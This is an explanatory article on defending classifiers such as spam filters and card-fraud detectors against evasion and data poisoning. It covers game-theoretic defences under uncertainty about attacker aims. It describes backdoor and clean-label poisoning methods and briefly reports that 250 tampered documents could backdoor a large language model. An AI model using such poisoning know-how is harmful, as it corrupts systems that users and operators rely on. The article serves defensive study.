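# Defending classifiers when the attacker's aims are unknown and the training data may be corrupted

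## The two difficulties and the terms needed to discuss them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Spam filters separate junk from legitimate mail, malware detectors separate harmful files from harmless ones, and banks' fraud detectors separate fraudulent card payments from legitimate ones. Companies that run chatbots also use classifiers to catch dangerous requests. In each case, some people benefit from the classifier's mistakes and try to cause them. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

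Defending a classifier is hard for two reasons. The defender rarely knows what the attacker wants, and usually does not know whether the training data has been corrupted, because checking every example would be impractical.

### How training works and what it takes for granted

Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They describe each example by its features, which are measurable properties such as the words in an email and the server that sent it. Each example also has a label, which is the right answer ("spam" or "honest"). A training algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average loss on the examples, where the loss measures how bad a rule's answer is on one example. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of training examples that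 the rule gets wrong.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the search in its usual form. The algorithm picks the rule f that minimises

Σ loss(y, f(x)) + λ·ρ(f)

where the sum runs over all training examples, x stands for an example's features and y for its label. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how heavily complication counts against it, which discourages rules that merely memorise the examples.

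But low loss on the training set is only a stand-in for what the defender wants, which is right answers on next week's mail, which nobody has labelled yet. The substitution works if training data and later data come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and many learning methods rely on it. The usual check on the result relies on it too. Developers hold back part of the labelled data and measure the error there, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) describe in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. If the labelled data is corrupted, the held-back sample is corrupted too. The assumption is always a little wrong because people write about new things, but an attacker breaks it on purpose, in whatever way helps the attack.

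### Kinds of attack

The attacker can create a mismatch between training data and later data by changing either one. *Evasion* changes an input after training so that the classifier misclassifies it, as when a spammer misspells the words that the filter weighs most heavily. *Poisoning* adds, alters or relabels training examples so that the trained classifier makes errors.

That distinction concerns when the attack happens. Barreno and colleagues add two more, concerning the harm it does and how broad it is. An *integrity attack* gets bad items accepted (false negatives), while an *availability attack* makes the classifier useless by causing errors on good items (false positives). A *targeted* attack concerns one or a few particular items, such as a single message that must get through, while an *indiscriminate* attack concerns a broad class, such as any spam. Together, the three distinctions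 give eight classes of attack, though Barreno and colleagues treat each distinction as a spectrum, especially breadth.

Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an availability attack more broadly, as interference with other users' timely and reliable access to a system. This includes attacks that only slow a model down or increase its energy use. They also classify poisoning aimed at a few chosen items as an integrity violation. A merchant who poisons a filter to make it block one rival's mail therefore commits a targeted availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' terms but an integrity violation in NIST's. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses "availability attack" more narrowly, only for methods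 that alter the entire training set. Barreno and colleagues' division is the most useful for a filter, because letting bad items in and keeping good items out usually hurt different people.

NIST's scheme also includes privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data and don't require the classifier to give a wrong answer. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a newer survey, sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. This is useful for studying how one compromise leads to another, but it puts less emphasis on the attacker's aims.

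Two forms of poisoning need names of their own, because both get past the obvious checks.

A *backdoor* is a pattern planted through training that changes the classifier's answer only when the pattern is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the pattern, and to the classifier's later inputs to present it. The classifier should behave normally on inputs without the pattern. Miller and colleagues point out that a drop in ordinary accuracy could reveal the attack, so the attacker has good reason to avoid one.

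In *clean-label poisoning*, every label is correct and the attacker only chooses or alters the examples. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic wherever outsiders supply the items and somebody else labels them. Their example is malware, where an attacker can submit files to a platform that collects suspicious software, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Barreno and colleagues give a toy example with email. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two. The harmless message is correctly labelled as honest, so checking the labels would reveal no errors, but training on it makes the filter more likely to pass the pitch.

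The usual measure of an attacker's influence over the training data is the *contamination fraction* ε, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If 30 of 1,000 examples come from the attacker, ε is 0.03. Barreno and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful at ε = 1, so the interesting cases are those with ε between 0 and 1.

However, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that 250 tampered documents could open a backdoor in a large language model, and that success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. If that holds more widely, a very large training set protects less against backdoors than a tiny corrupted share ε would suggest.

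### Why the attacker's aim is hard to estimate

An attacker's aim is the outcome the attacker wants from the classifier, along with the gains and losses the attacker assigns to it. Barreno and colleagues express it as a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of item, true label and assigned label. For simplicity, they mostly assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but they do not depend on this assumption, and it often does not hold for real attackers. For example, when a filter discards a job offer, the recipient loses a great deal and the average spammer gains nothing.

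A defender can't easily estimate what an error is worth to an attacker, because attackers conceal both this and who they are. Their aims also differ. Barreno and colleagues contrast a virus author, who wants a virus to pass as harmless, with an unscrupulous merchant, who wants traffic to a competitor's shop blocked as an intrusion. The range of aims has widened since. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes. Vassilev and colleagues report that the intent was to claim unemployment benefits. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who subtly alter their pictures before posting them so that AI systems learn less from them. It also describes activists who want to make the models less useful overall, and whose aims a defender would misjudge by assuming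 that every attacker wants money.

Attackers adapt as well. Miller and colleagues call a defence proactive when the defender builds it without specific knowledge of the attacker's strategy or objectives, and an attack reactive when it exploits knowledge of the defence. A reactive attacker has the advantage of moving second. Miller and colleagues cite a detector of evasion attacks, trained on known attacks, that caught those attacks but did poorly against an unfamiliar strategy. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which attacks designed against particular defences bypassed 13 of them. This adaptation makes past attacks unreliable evidence of the attacker's aims. Attackers respond to the filter in use at the time, so a change in their behaviour may reflect a new aim or only a new filter.

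The defender also sees a skewed sample of attacks. One of the few field studies that Vassilev and colleagues cite looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, which sent the cases it classified with low confidence to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 in which somebody had manipulated the page to evade the detector, by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excluded any manipulated page that the detector had passed with high confidence, so these simple methods may not be typical of real attacks.

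To see how much a wrong guess about the attacker's aim matters, suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and blocks those that score 7 or higher. Honest mail never scores above 4. A spammer sends 100 messages that would each score 8, but disguised wording lowers each score to 5, so they all get through. The defender responds by blocking messages that score 5 or higher, which stops all 100 and still lets honest mail through.

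Now suppose the attacker is a merchant who wants the filter to block a rival's 200 order confirmations, which normally score 3. The merchant sends out junk email full of the rival's name and products, and recipients correctly mark it as spam. At the next retraining, the filter starts treating those words as signs of spam, and the confirmations' scores rise to 5. Barreno and colleagues tried attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, a real filter.

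| Filter blocks from | Spam delivered, if the spammer attacks | Honest mail blocked, if the merchant attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 upwards | 100 | 0 |
| 5 upwards | 0 | 200 |

Blocking from a score of 5 defeats the spammer but lets the merchant succeed completely. No threshold can stop both, because disguised spam and smeared confirmations have the same score, so the defender has to bet on who is attacking. Let p be the probability that it is the spammer, and let one lost confirmation be k times as bad as one delivered spam. Blocking from 5 is the better choice only if 100p > 200k(1 − p). If the two errors are equally bad, p must exceed two thirds. If a lost confirmation is ten times as bad, the defender must be more than 95 per cent sure of facing the spammer, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence.

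### Why labels are costly and unchecked data suspect

Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels, for instance by manual classification or watching what an item does on a test system. Both take time, often an expert's. Almost anyone can recognise a fake lottery win, but an analyst may have to take an unfamiliar program apart or run it in isolation to tell whether it is malicious. Some labels also come late, however much the defender spends. A fraudulent card payment may look like any other until the cardholder reads the statement and complains, and by then the thief may have changed methods. People also disagree about some labels, such as whether an unwanted newsletter is spam, and antivirus engines sometimes label the same file differently.

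Many defenders therefore take data from outside. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, say that some organisations and individuals have to collect data from untrusted sources because gathering and labelling their own is too slow and expensive. Using these sources to save on labelling gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot rather than a classifier, learned from its users in a similar way and lasted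 less than a day in 2016. These few incidents cannot show how common poisoning is, and Vassilev and colleagues do not measure whether the Gmail attempt succeeded. But all three systems kept learning from data that strangers sent, as many filters must to stay current. Cinà and colleagues add a case of false labelling, in which extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as baby strollers for Jews, to corrupt Google's image search.

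Miller and colleagues distinguish two situations a defender may face. In the first, the defender starts with a clean training set, worries only about later additions, and can test whether new examples make the classifier worse. In the second, called the embedded scenario, the training set may be poisoned from the start, and the defender has no time stamps or records of origin to identify a clean part, and so no trustworthy data for comparison.

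Planted errors are more troubling than accidental ones because they behave differently. Every large data set contains accidental errors, and training usually works despite a modest number of them. The difference appears even when summarising a list of 100 numbers with a single number. This is a simple kind of training, since the summary is chosen to be close to the data. The mean is the number with the lowest average squared distance from the data, and the median, the middle value, has the lowest average absolute distance.

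Suppose 97 values in a list are 0 and an attacker plants 3 more at 100. The mean is 3 and the median is 0. If the attacker plants the three at 1,000,000 instead, the mean becomes 30,000 and the median stays at 0. In general, when the clean values are 0 and a fraction ε of the list is planted at v, the mean is εv, so the attacker can set the mean to any number by choosing v. The median stays at 0 until the planted values make up half of the list.

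Honest errors would rarely shift the mean this way. If people misread a gauge, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors largely cancel, and more readings bring the average closer to the truth. More data does not reduce the effect of a constant share of planted values. If 300 of 10,000 numbers are 100 and the rest are 0, the mean is still 3. Honest errors can lean one way, as when thousands of people press the spam button because they cannot find the unsubscribe link. But those people did not choose their mistakes to do the most damage, and they will not choose new ones once the defender has corrected for the old.

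The median ignores rare extreme values even when they are genuine. Suppose the three values at 100 record money stolen from three customers out of a hundred. The median is still 0, even though a fraud detector is meant to find those three values.

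## Spam and card fraud: assigning probabilities to what the attacker wants

The choice between stopping the spammer and stopping the merchant depended on p, the probability that the attacker was the spammer. That calculation treated both attacks as fixed. Real attackers look at the filter and change what they send, so the defender also has to predict their response. Researchers use game theory for this, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a utility for each player, which is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. Many papers instead use costs, which the players try to minimize.

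An early example is *Adversarial classification*, which Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004. As Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi describe it in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, each player makes one move. The spammer may alter spam but not honest mail, and the filter then labels each message. Both sides have a utility for every combination of true and assigned labels, and the defender knows both sets of utilities.

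Suppose that a delivered spam message earns the spammer 20 cents and that every changed word costs 5 cents in lost sales. The spammer will change up to three words to get a message through, because changing four would cost as much as the message earns. When a message looks honest, a defender who knows these figures can work out which ordinary spam messages would turn into it after three changes or fewer, and how common those were in the training data. If they were common enough, the filter should block the message.

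According to Zhou and colleagues, the spammer in Dalvi's game knows everything about the filter, and the defender assumes that the spammer always makes the best move and that nobody has corrupted the training set. The defender therefore knows what the spammer wants. Later researchers replaced the known utilities with probabilities, but they still assumed that the training data was clean.

### Choosing at the same time or one after the other

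In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models spam filtering as a simultaneous game. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the defender the leader, because a spammer can send test messages to a filter and see which get through.

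Their filter gives each message a score s = w·x, where x lists the message's features and w the weight of each feature. A high score means spam. The sender can replace x with an altered version x′, which changes the score to s′. The two sides then have these costs:

filter's cost = Σ aᵢ · loss(sᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/2) · ‖w‖²

sender's cost = Σ cᵢ · log(1 + exp(sᵢ′)) + (r/2n) · Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The sums run over the n training messages, and yᵢ is the true label of message i. The weights aᵢ and cᵢ are how much message i matters to the filter and to the sender. The sender wants a low score but is penalized for every change to the message, and r sets the weight of that penalty. A single imaginary sender represents everyone who writes email, honest or not. With the smallest penalty Brückner and Scheffer tried, this sender added about 15 words to the average spam message and deleted about 18, but changed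 only about three words in the average honest message.

These two costs are not exact opposites, and Brückner and Scheffer think they should not be. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the defender does best with a minimax strategy, which minimizes the greatest possible loss. A defender who uses that strategy against a spammer who only wants money is guarding against malice that the spammer does not have.

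Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which playing a Nash equilibrium is the right choice for the defender: the spammer must be rational and play the equilibrium too, there must be only one equilibrium, and the spammer must have no information about the filter before writing the spam. If the spammer departs from the equilibrium, both players may do arbitrarily badly. The same can happen if there are two equilibria and the players pick different ones.

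The leader-follower game assumes only that the spammer is rational. For each candidate filter, the defender works out the sender's best response, then picks the filter with the lowest loss after that response. Zhou and colleagues describe other games in which the spammer leads and the defender follows. Brückner and Scheffer object that this reverses the actual situation, since a defender who could see the coming change in spam would only have to train on it. But making the defender the leader amounts to assuming that the attacker is fully informed, which Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer consider usually pessimistic.

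Brückner and Scheffer tested both kinds of game on four collections of email, each with between 75,496 and 169,612 messages. They trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then ran it on the later messages, in date order and split into 20 slices. They compared the filters on each slice by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. The table shows how often the leader-follower filter with the sender's cost given above was significantly better or worse than four others.

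| Compared with | Slices where it was better | Slices where it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a standard method that ignores attackers) | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression (another standard method) | 57 | 5 |
| Leader-follower filter that assumes the worst case | 48 | 9 |
| Nash equilibrium filter | 16 | 14 |

Modelling the spammer made a large difference, but the order of moves made almost none. The filter built for the worst case did worse than both of the filters that gave the sender a motive. These results are indirect evidence about attacks, because the spammers who wrote the messages were responding to the filters of their day, not to those in the experiment. Brückner and Scheffer found that filters that modelled the spammer stayed accurate for longer. The advantage nearly disappeared in a collection that spanned only about three months, and more training data narrowed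 it in the one collection where they varied the amount.

The defender in these games still needs to know cᵢ, the value of each message to its sender. Brückner and Scheffer did not know these values and gave every message the same weight.

### A prior over the attacker's stakes

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender be uncertain about those weights. The defender states a prior probability distribution over the possible weights and plans for each possibility in proportion to its probability. Games in which a player holds such beliefs about another's utilities are called Bayesian games.

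As the title indicates, this is regression and not classification. The system predicts a number and pays for the squared distance from the right one. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the two costs in this form:

filter's cost = Σ aᵢ(sᵢ′ − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²

attacker's cost = Σ cᵢ(sᵢ′ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

zᵢ is the number the attacker wants the system to predict. For a spam email, the right answer yᵢ might be 1 and the attacker's target zᵢ might be 0. The attacker knows the weights cᵢ, but the defender knows only the prior over them.

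For a given filter, the attacker's best response has an exact formula:

x′ = x − [c(s − z) / (1 + c‖w‖²)] · w

The attacker shifts the message's features in proportion to the filter's weights, since that lowers the score fastest for a given amount of change. Multiplying through by w shows that the distance between the score and the attacker's target shrinks from s − z to (s − z)/(1 + c‖w‖²). Large weights help the attacker, because a small change in a heavily weighted feature moves the score a long way.

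Suppose a filter has ‖w‖² = 1, and an attacker wants to lower a spam message's score from 1 to a target of 0. An attacker with stakes of c = 1 lowers the score to 0.5, and one with c = 9 lowers it to 0.1. If the two are equally likely, the defender should expect an average score of 0.3. A defender who instead plans for the average attacker, with c = 5, expects a score of about 0.17. The two estimates differ because the score does not change linearly with c, so the defender needs the whole prior and not just its mean.

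A Bayesian equilibrium consists of one filter and a plan that states what the attacker would do at every possible value of c. The filter has the lowest expected cost given the plan and the prior, and each entry in the plan is the attacker's best response to the filter.

Großhans and colleagues work out conditions under which there is exactly one such equilibrium. This matters for the same reason as in the games without a prior, since a defender who aims at one equilibrium while the attacker plays another has no guarantee of anything. Their uniqueness condition covers squared costs like those above. Guo and colleagues extend it to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss common in spam filtering, and the argument is short enough to give here. Write β for both players' strategies together, and T(β) for the slopes of each player's cost with respect to that player's own strategy.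 Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, averaged over the prior. At an equilibrium β, no small permitted change helps either player, which means that ⟨T(β), β′ − β⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted β′. Guo and colleagues then require that

⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ > 0 whenever β and β′ differ.

Suppose β and β′ were two different equilibria. Then ⟨T(β), β′ − β⟩ and ⟨T(β′), β − β′⟩ would both be at least zero. Adding them gives ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≤ 0, which contradicts the requirement. So there is at most one equilibrium, and exactly one if the sets of permitted strategies are also bounded. Roughly, the requirement means that each player's objective depends more strongly on that player's own choices than on the opponent's. It is more likely to fail when the attacker has a lot at stake and faces little penalty for making changes.

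Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, without minimax, on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails. They averaged their results over ten random splits, each with 500 emails for training and 500 others for testing. After training each filter, they drew 500 sets of attacker weights from the prior, altered the test emails as attackers with those weights would, and measured the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth). They tried Gaussian, gamma and lognormal priors. Their Nash strategy assumed that the attacker's weights equalled the prior's mean.

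When the prior was narrow, the Nash strategy and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) had fairly low errors. When it was wide, both did badly, and Guo and colleagues' method for computing the Bayesian strategy had the lowest error. It also beat the method of Großhans and colleagues, which recomputes each side's response in turn and approximates the attacker's. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the average attacker is a poor guide only if attackers differ a lot.

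This result has three limitations. The experiment used real emails but simulated the attackers, and it drew them from the same prior that the filter used. It therefore measures the benefit of a correct prior but doesn't test a wrong one. Lower squared error also doesn't guarantee better filtering. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, it blocks spam messages with predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 alike, though the errors are 0.4 and 0.1.

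Guo and colleagues compute the defender's strategy by substituting the attacker's response formula into the filter's cost and minimising the result. The defender therefore moves first and accounts for how the attacker would respond to each filter, whereas in a simultaneous equilibrium the defender takes the altered emails as given. The two solutions generally differ when the game is not zero-sum, so some of the improvement over the older method may come from moving first.

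The prior also leaves out uncertainty about the attacker's target, z. In this version, the defender knows z and is unsure only how strongly the attacker wants it. A defender who can't tell whether they face the spammer or the merchant doesn't know z, so the prior doesn't cover their case.

### Flagging card payments at random

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) apply the prior to classification in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. Their defender faces several possible types of attacker, each with its own gains and losses, and assigns a probability to each type. The defender may use any classifier and may choose between classifiers at random. An example with card payments shows why randomness helps.

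A fraudster can try to make a payment that brings in 900 if the bank misses it. If the bank catches it, a bold fraudster loses 100 and a cautious one loses 900, perhaps because the cautious one has more to fear from the police. The bank thinks the two types equally likely. If the bank flags such payments with probability π, the fraudster's expected gain is

900(1 − π) − 100π = 900 − 1,000π for the bold type, and

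900(1 − π) − 900π = 900 − 1,800π for the cautious type.

Flagging payments with probability 0.5 removes the cautious fraudster's profit, and flagging them with probability 0.9 removes the bold one's too, so the bank can make fraud unprofitable without flagging every payment.

But the bank also flags honest customers whose payments look the same. Let F be the cost of flagging all the honest look-alikes that arrive for each fraudster. If there are 300 of them and each false alarm costs 1 in staff time and annoyance, F is 300. Assume, as Roussillon and Loiseau do, that the fraudster's gain is the bank's loss and vice versa, apart from the cost of false alarms. Assume too that a fraudster who expects no profit stays away. The bank's expected loss per fraudster is then 900 if it flags nothing, 200 + 0.5F if it flags half of these payments, and 0.9F if it flags nine tenths. The 200 comes from the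 bold fraudsters, who make up half of the total and still expect to make 400 each.

| Cost of each false alarm (300 look-alikes) | Flag none | Flag with probability 0.5 | Flag with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (F = 300) | 900 | 350 | **270** |
| 3 (F = 900) | 900 | **650** | 810 |
| 5 (F = 1,500) | **900** | 950 | 1,350 |

The bank should flag with probability 0.9 if F is below 500, with probability 0.5 if F is between 500 and 1,400, and not at all if F is higher. No rate in between beats all three, because the expected loss changes linearly with the flagging rate until one type of fraudster is deterred. A bank that planned for the average fraudster, who loses 500 when caught, would flag with probability 900/1,400, or about 0.64. With F at 300, that costs about 321 instead of 270, because the rate is higher than needed to deter cautious fraudsters but too low to deter bold ones.

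The assumption that the bank gains what a caught fraudster loses is odd, since the bank receives no money when a fraudster goes to prison. If the bank gains nothing from catching anyone, the same three choices remain and the boundaries move to 562.50 and 1,350, so the assumption makes little difference, at least in this example.

Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the best defence has this shape in general. Let Uᵢ(v) be what an attacker of type i gains if the classifier misses item v, and Dᵢ(v) what that attacker loses if it catches v. Suppose the defender decides to let type i gain at most Gᵢ on average. Then the probability π(v) of flagging v must satisfy

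Uᵢ(v) − π(v)·[Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)] ≤ Gᵢ for every type i.

Any flagging beyond that only adds false alarms, so the best choice is the lowest probability that satisfies the condition for all the types:

π(v) = the greatest of 0 and [Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)] over all types i.

With both allowances at 0, the probability in the fraud example is 900/1,000 = 0.9 for the bold type and 900/1,800 = 0.5 for the cautious one, and the bank has to use the greater. Allowing the bold type a gain of 400 lowers the probability the bank has to use to 0.5.

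This result means the defender does not have to search every possible classifier. With 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion possible items, and a classifier can treat each of them in two ways. If there are two types of attacker, two numbers, G₁ and G₂, determine the classifier. The defender chooses them to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of the attackers' gains and the losses from false alarms.

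To apply the result, the defender draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and flags every item for which π(v) is at least t. An item with π(v) = 0.9 is flagged in nine draws out of ten. Each draw produces a threshold rule, but the threshold applies to a function of the attackers' payoffs rather than to the usual estimate of how suspicious an item looks. An item that honest customers never send may not be worth flagging if it would earn a fraudster nothing.

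Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. They use only the amount of each payment, A, and a single type of fraudster, who gains A if missed and loses nothing if caught. A false alarm costs the bank a small fraction, ℓ, of the payment. They replace the recorded frauds with an imaginary fraudster who always makes the most profitable response to the bank's classifier. The bank flags a €700 payment with probability of about 0.9 when ℓ = 0.006 and about 0.1 when ℓ = 0.074.

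With one type and no penalty, the formula shrinks to π = 1 − G/A, which makes the numbers easy to interpret. A probability of 0.9 at €700 means that G is about €70. The bank never flags payments below that and flags half of those at €140, and the fraudster expects €70 from any payment above the limit, however large. To see how the bank arrives at €70, consider what happens if it raises G by one euro. Each fraud costs it one euro more. Each honest payment above G becomes less likely to get a flag by 1/A, and since a false alarm on it costs ℓA, the bank saves ℓ. The best G is where the two effects balance:

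share of honest payments above G = (fraud rate) / (honest rate × ℓ)

At ℓ = 0.006, the bank should set G so that about 29 per cent of honest payments exceed it, and at ℓ = 0.074 only about 2.3 per cent. To set G, the bank needs to know how large honest payments are, how common fraud is and how much false alarms cost. It doesn't need the sizes of past frauds, which would be an unreliable guide because a fraudster would change the amount as soon as the rule changed.

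Roussillon and Loiseau present the experiment as an illustration, not a system ready for use. It leaves out the most interesting part of their theory, because with only one type of fraudster the bank has no uncertainty about which type it faces. They tried games with several types, but only on artificial data. The card experiment also does not measure how much fraud the method would stop. Its fraudster loses nothing when caught, so he can try again without penalty. If the bank decided independently each time, ten attempts at a payment that it flags with probability 0.9 would succeed at least once with a probability of about 65 per cent. A real bank would have to block the card after the first flag.

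### Learning from repeated play

Roussillon and Loiseau also show how a defender can start with no training data and adjust the allowances as items arrive. After each item, the defender learns whether it was an attack and, if so, which type of attacker sent it. If the attacker was type i, the defender slightly lowers the allowance Gᵢ, which makes the classifier stricter. If the item was honest but had some chance of being flagged, the defender raises the allowance that created that chance. The adjustments shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number.

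They measure success by regret, which is the total loss over T rounds minus the loss of the best fixed rule, allowing for the way attackers would have responded to that rule. They prove that

regret ≤ D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)L²

Here D measures how wide a range of allowances the defender considers, and L limits how much the loss can change when an allowance changes slightly. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls towards zero. If the defender learned a separate flagging probability for every possible item, D² would be the number of possible items, and the bound would be useless for any classifier with more than a few features.

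The proof assumes that every attacker sees the current rule and chooses the best response to it. It also assumes that the defender knows each type's gains and losses and soon learns the true label of every item, including those that got through. In card fraud, the true label often arrives late, and working out whether the fraudster was bold or cautious may take much longer or prove impossible.

### Where the prior comes from

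One objection is that the defender has replaced an unknown aim with an unknown probability distribution. Past attacks are a poor source for estimating that distribution because earlier filters shaped them.

The defender may not need to know the probabilities very precisely. Let p be the bank's probability that a fraudster is bold. Flagging with probability 0.9 costs less than flagging with probability 0.5 whenever F is less than 1,000p. If F is 300, the bank chooses 0.9 for every p above 0.3, so a rough estimate is enough unless it falls near 0.3. An estimate on the wrong side of 0.3 can be expensive. A bank that puts p at 0.2 flags half of these payments and expects to lose 230 per fraudster. If all the fraudsters turn out to be bold, it loses 550 per fraudster, about twice the 270 it would have lost by flagging with probability 0.9.

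Roussillon and Loiseau remove the need to state the probabilities in advance. Their training method estimates the best allowances from a sample of labelled items, and the probability that it finds an exactly optimal set approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows. But the sample has to identify the type of attacker behind each attack, or the proportions of the types stay unknown. The defender also has to supply the list of types and what each one gains and loses. The labels have to be correct too, so handling unknown aims this way makes the defender more dependent on trustworthy data.

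Leaving an attacker type off the list may be worse than misjudging its probability. Suppose some fraudsters lose nothing when caught, because they work through people who take the blame. They still make an average of 90 per attempt when the bank flags with probability 0.9, and 450 when it flags with probability 0.5. The merchant who wants a rival's mail blocked does not fit Roussillon and Loiseau's model at all, because attackers in that model choose only their own items and the distribution of honest items is fixed.

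### Opponents who do not play the equilibrium

Spammers and fraudsters may not calculate as these games require. Some experiment, copy others or make mistakes. How much this matters depends on the game. In Brückner and Scheffer's simultaneous game, a sender who departs from the equilibrium may do any amount of damage to the defender. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, because each attack is zero-sum once false alarms are set aside. If the payoffs and the prior are right, an attacker who plays badly can't leave the defender worse off than at equilibrium.

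That guarantee comes from the assumption that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, which Brückner and Scheffer had rejected as unrealistic. Roussillon and Loiseau reply that the assumption makes sense for fraud, where the bank often has to reimburse the customer, and that their results still hold if the bank loses only a fixed fraction of what the fraudster gains. A fixed fraction seems reasonable for stolen money but much less so for spam, where a delivered message may earn the sender a fraction of a cent and waste a minute of the reader's time.

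According to Zhou and colleagues, a player who sticks to the equilibrium gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. In the bank example with F at 900, the bank's equilibrium strategy is to flag with probability 0.5, and it loses 650 per fraudster. If the fraudsters always attacked regardless of the flagging rate, the bank could flag everything and lose only 400, assuming it gains what they lose. But the fraudsters might notice, so Zhou and colleagues advise staying with the equilibrium unless the odds are clearly favourable. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender simulates the attacker's decision instead of relying on an equilibrium.

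### Several attackers and the cost of computing

In 2016, Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed a different way to handle unknown attacker types, which they call a nested Stackelberg game. As Zhou and colleagues explain it, some attackers alter their data heavily and others only slightly, and some tamper with harmless items as well as harmful ones. A single classifier is unlikely to suit all of them, so the defender first solves a separate leader-follower game against each type, which yields one classifier per type. These classifiers become the defender's possible moves in a larger game, which includes a prior over the types. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which the defender picks a classifier at random for each item, with fixed probabilities.

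Suppose the solution is to use a classifier built for mild attackers 70 per cent of the time and one built for aggressive attackers otherwise. If a spammer tunes a message to get past the first classifier but the second still catches it, the message will get through only 70 per cent of the time, and the spammer's test messages will get inconsistent results. Zhou and colleagues report that such mixtures are quite effective. But the defender still has to supply the attacker types and their probabilities, and can choose only among the classifiers from the separate games. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the defender can use any classifier and still needs only one number per type.

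They can do this because their game is close to zero-sum. In general, finding the leader's best strategy against several types of follower is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even with one type, the sender's problem is nested inside the filter's, and problems of this kind are NP-hard even in their simplest form. Brückner and Scheffer avoided this difficulty by allowing an altered message to have any feature values, even impossible ones such as a fraction of a word. A standard solver may still stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it, and most of their game-based filters took considerably longer to train than ordinary ones.

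Guo and colleagues avoid part of the computation when the prior contains only a limited number of possible attackers. At each step, their method picks one attacker at random, in proportion to its probability, and updates the filter and that attacker's response. The computation per step therefore does not grow with the number of attackers. The expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but only under a stronger form of the condition that makes the equilibrium unique. They did not use this method in their spam experiment, which used squared costs and the exact formula for the attacker's response.

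## Malware detection: simulating an attacker whose aims are uncertain

A Bayesian equilibrium in a simultaneous game requires the defender's prior over the attacker's stakes to be common knowledge, meaning that the attacker knows the prior and each side knows that the other knows it. This is a strange assumption for malware, because malware writers hide what they want and security companies hide how their detectors work.

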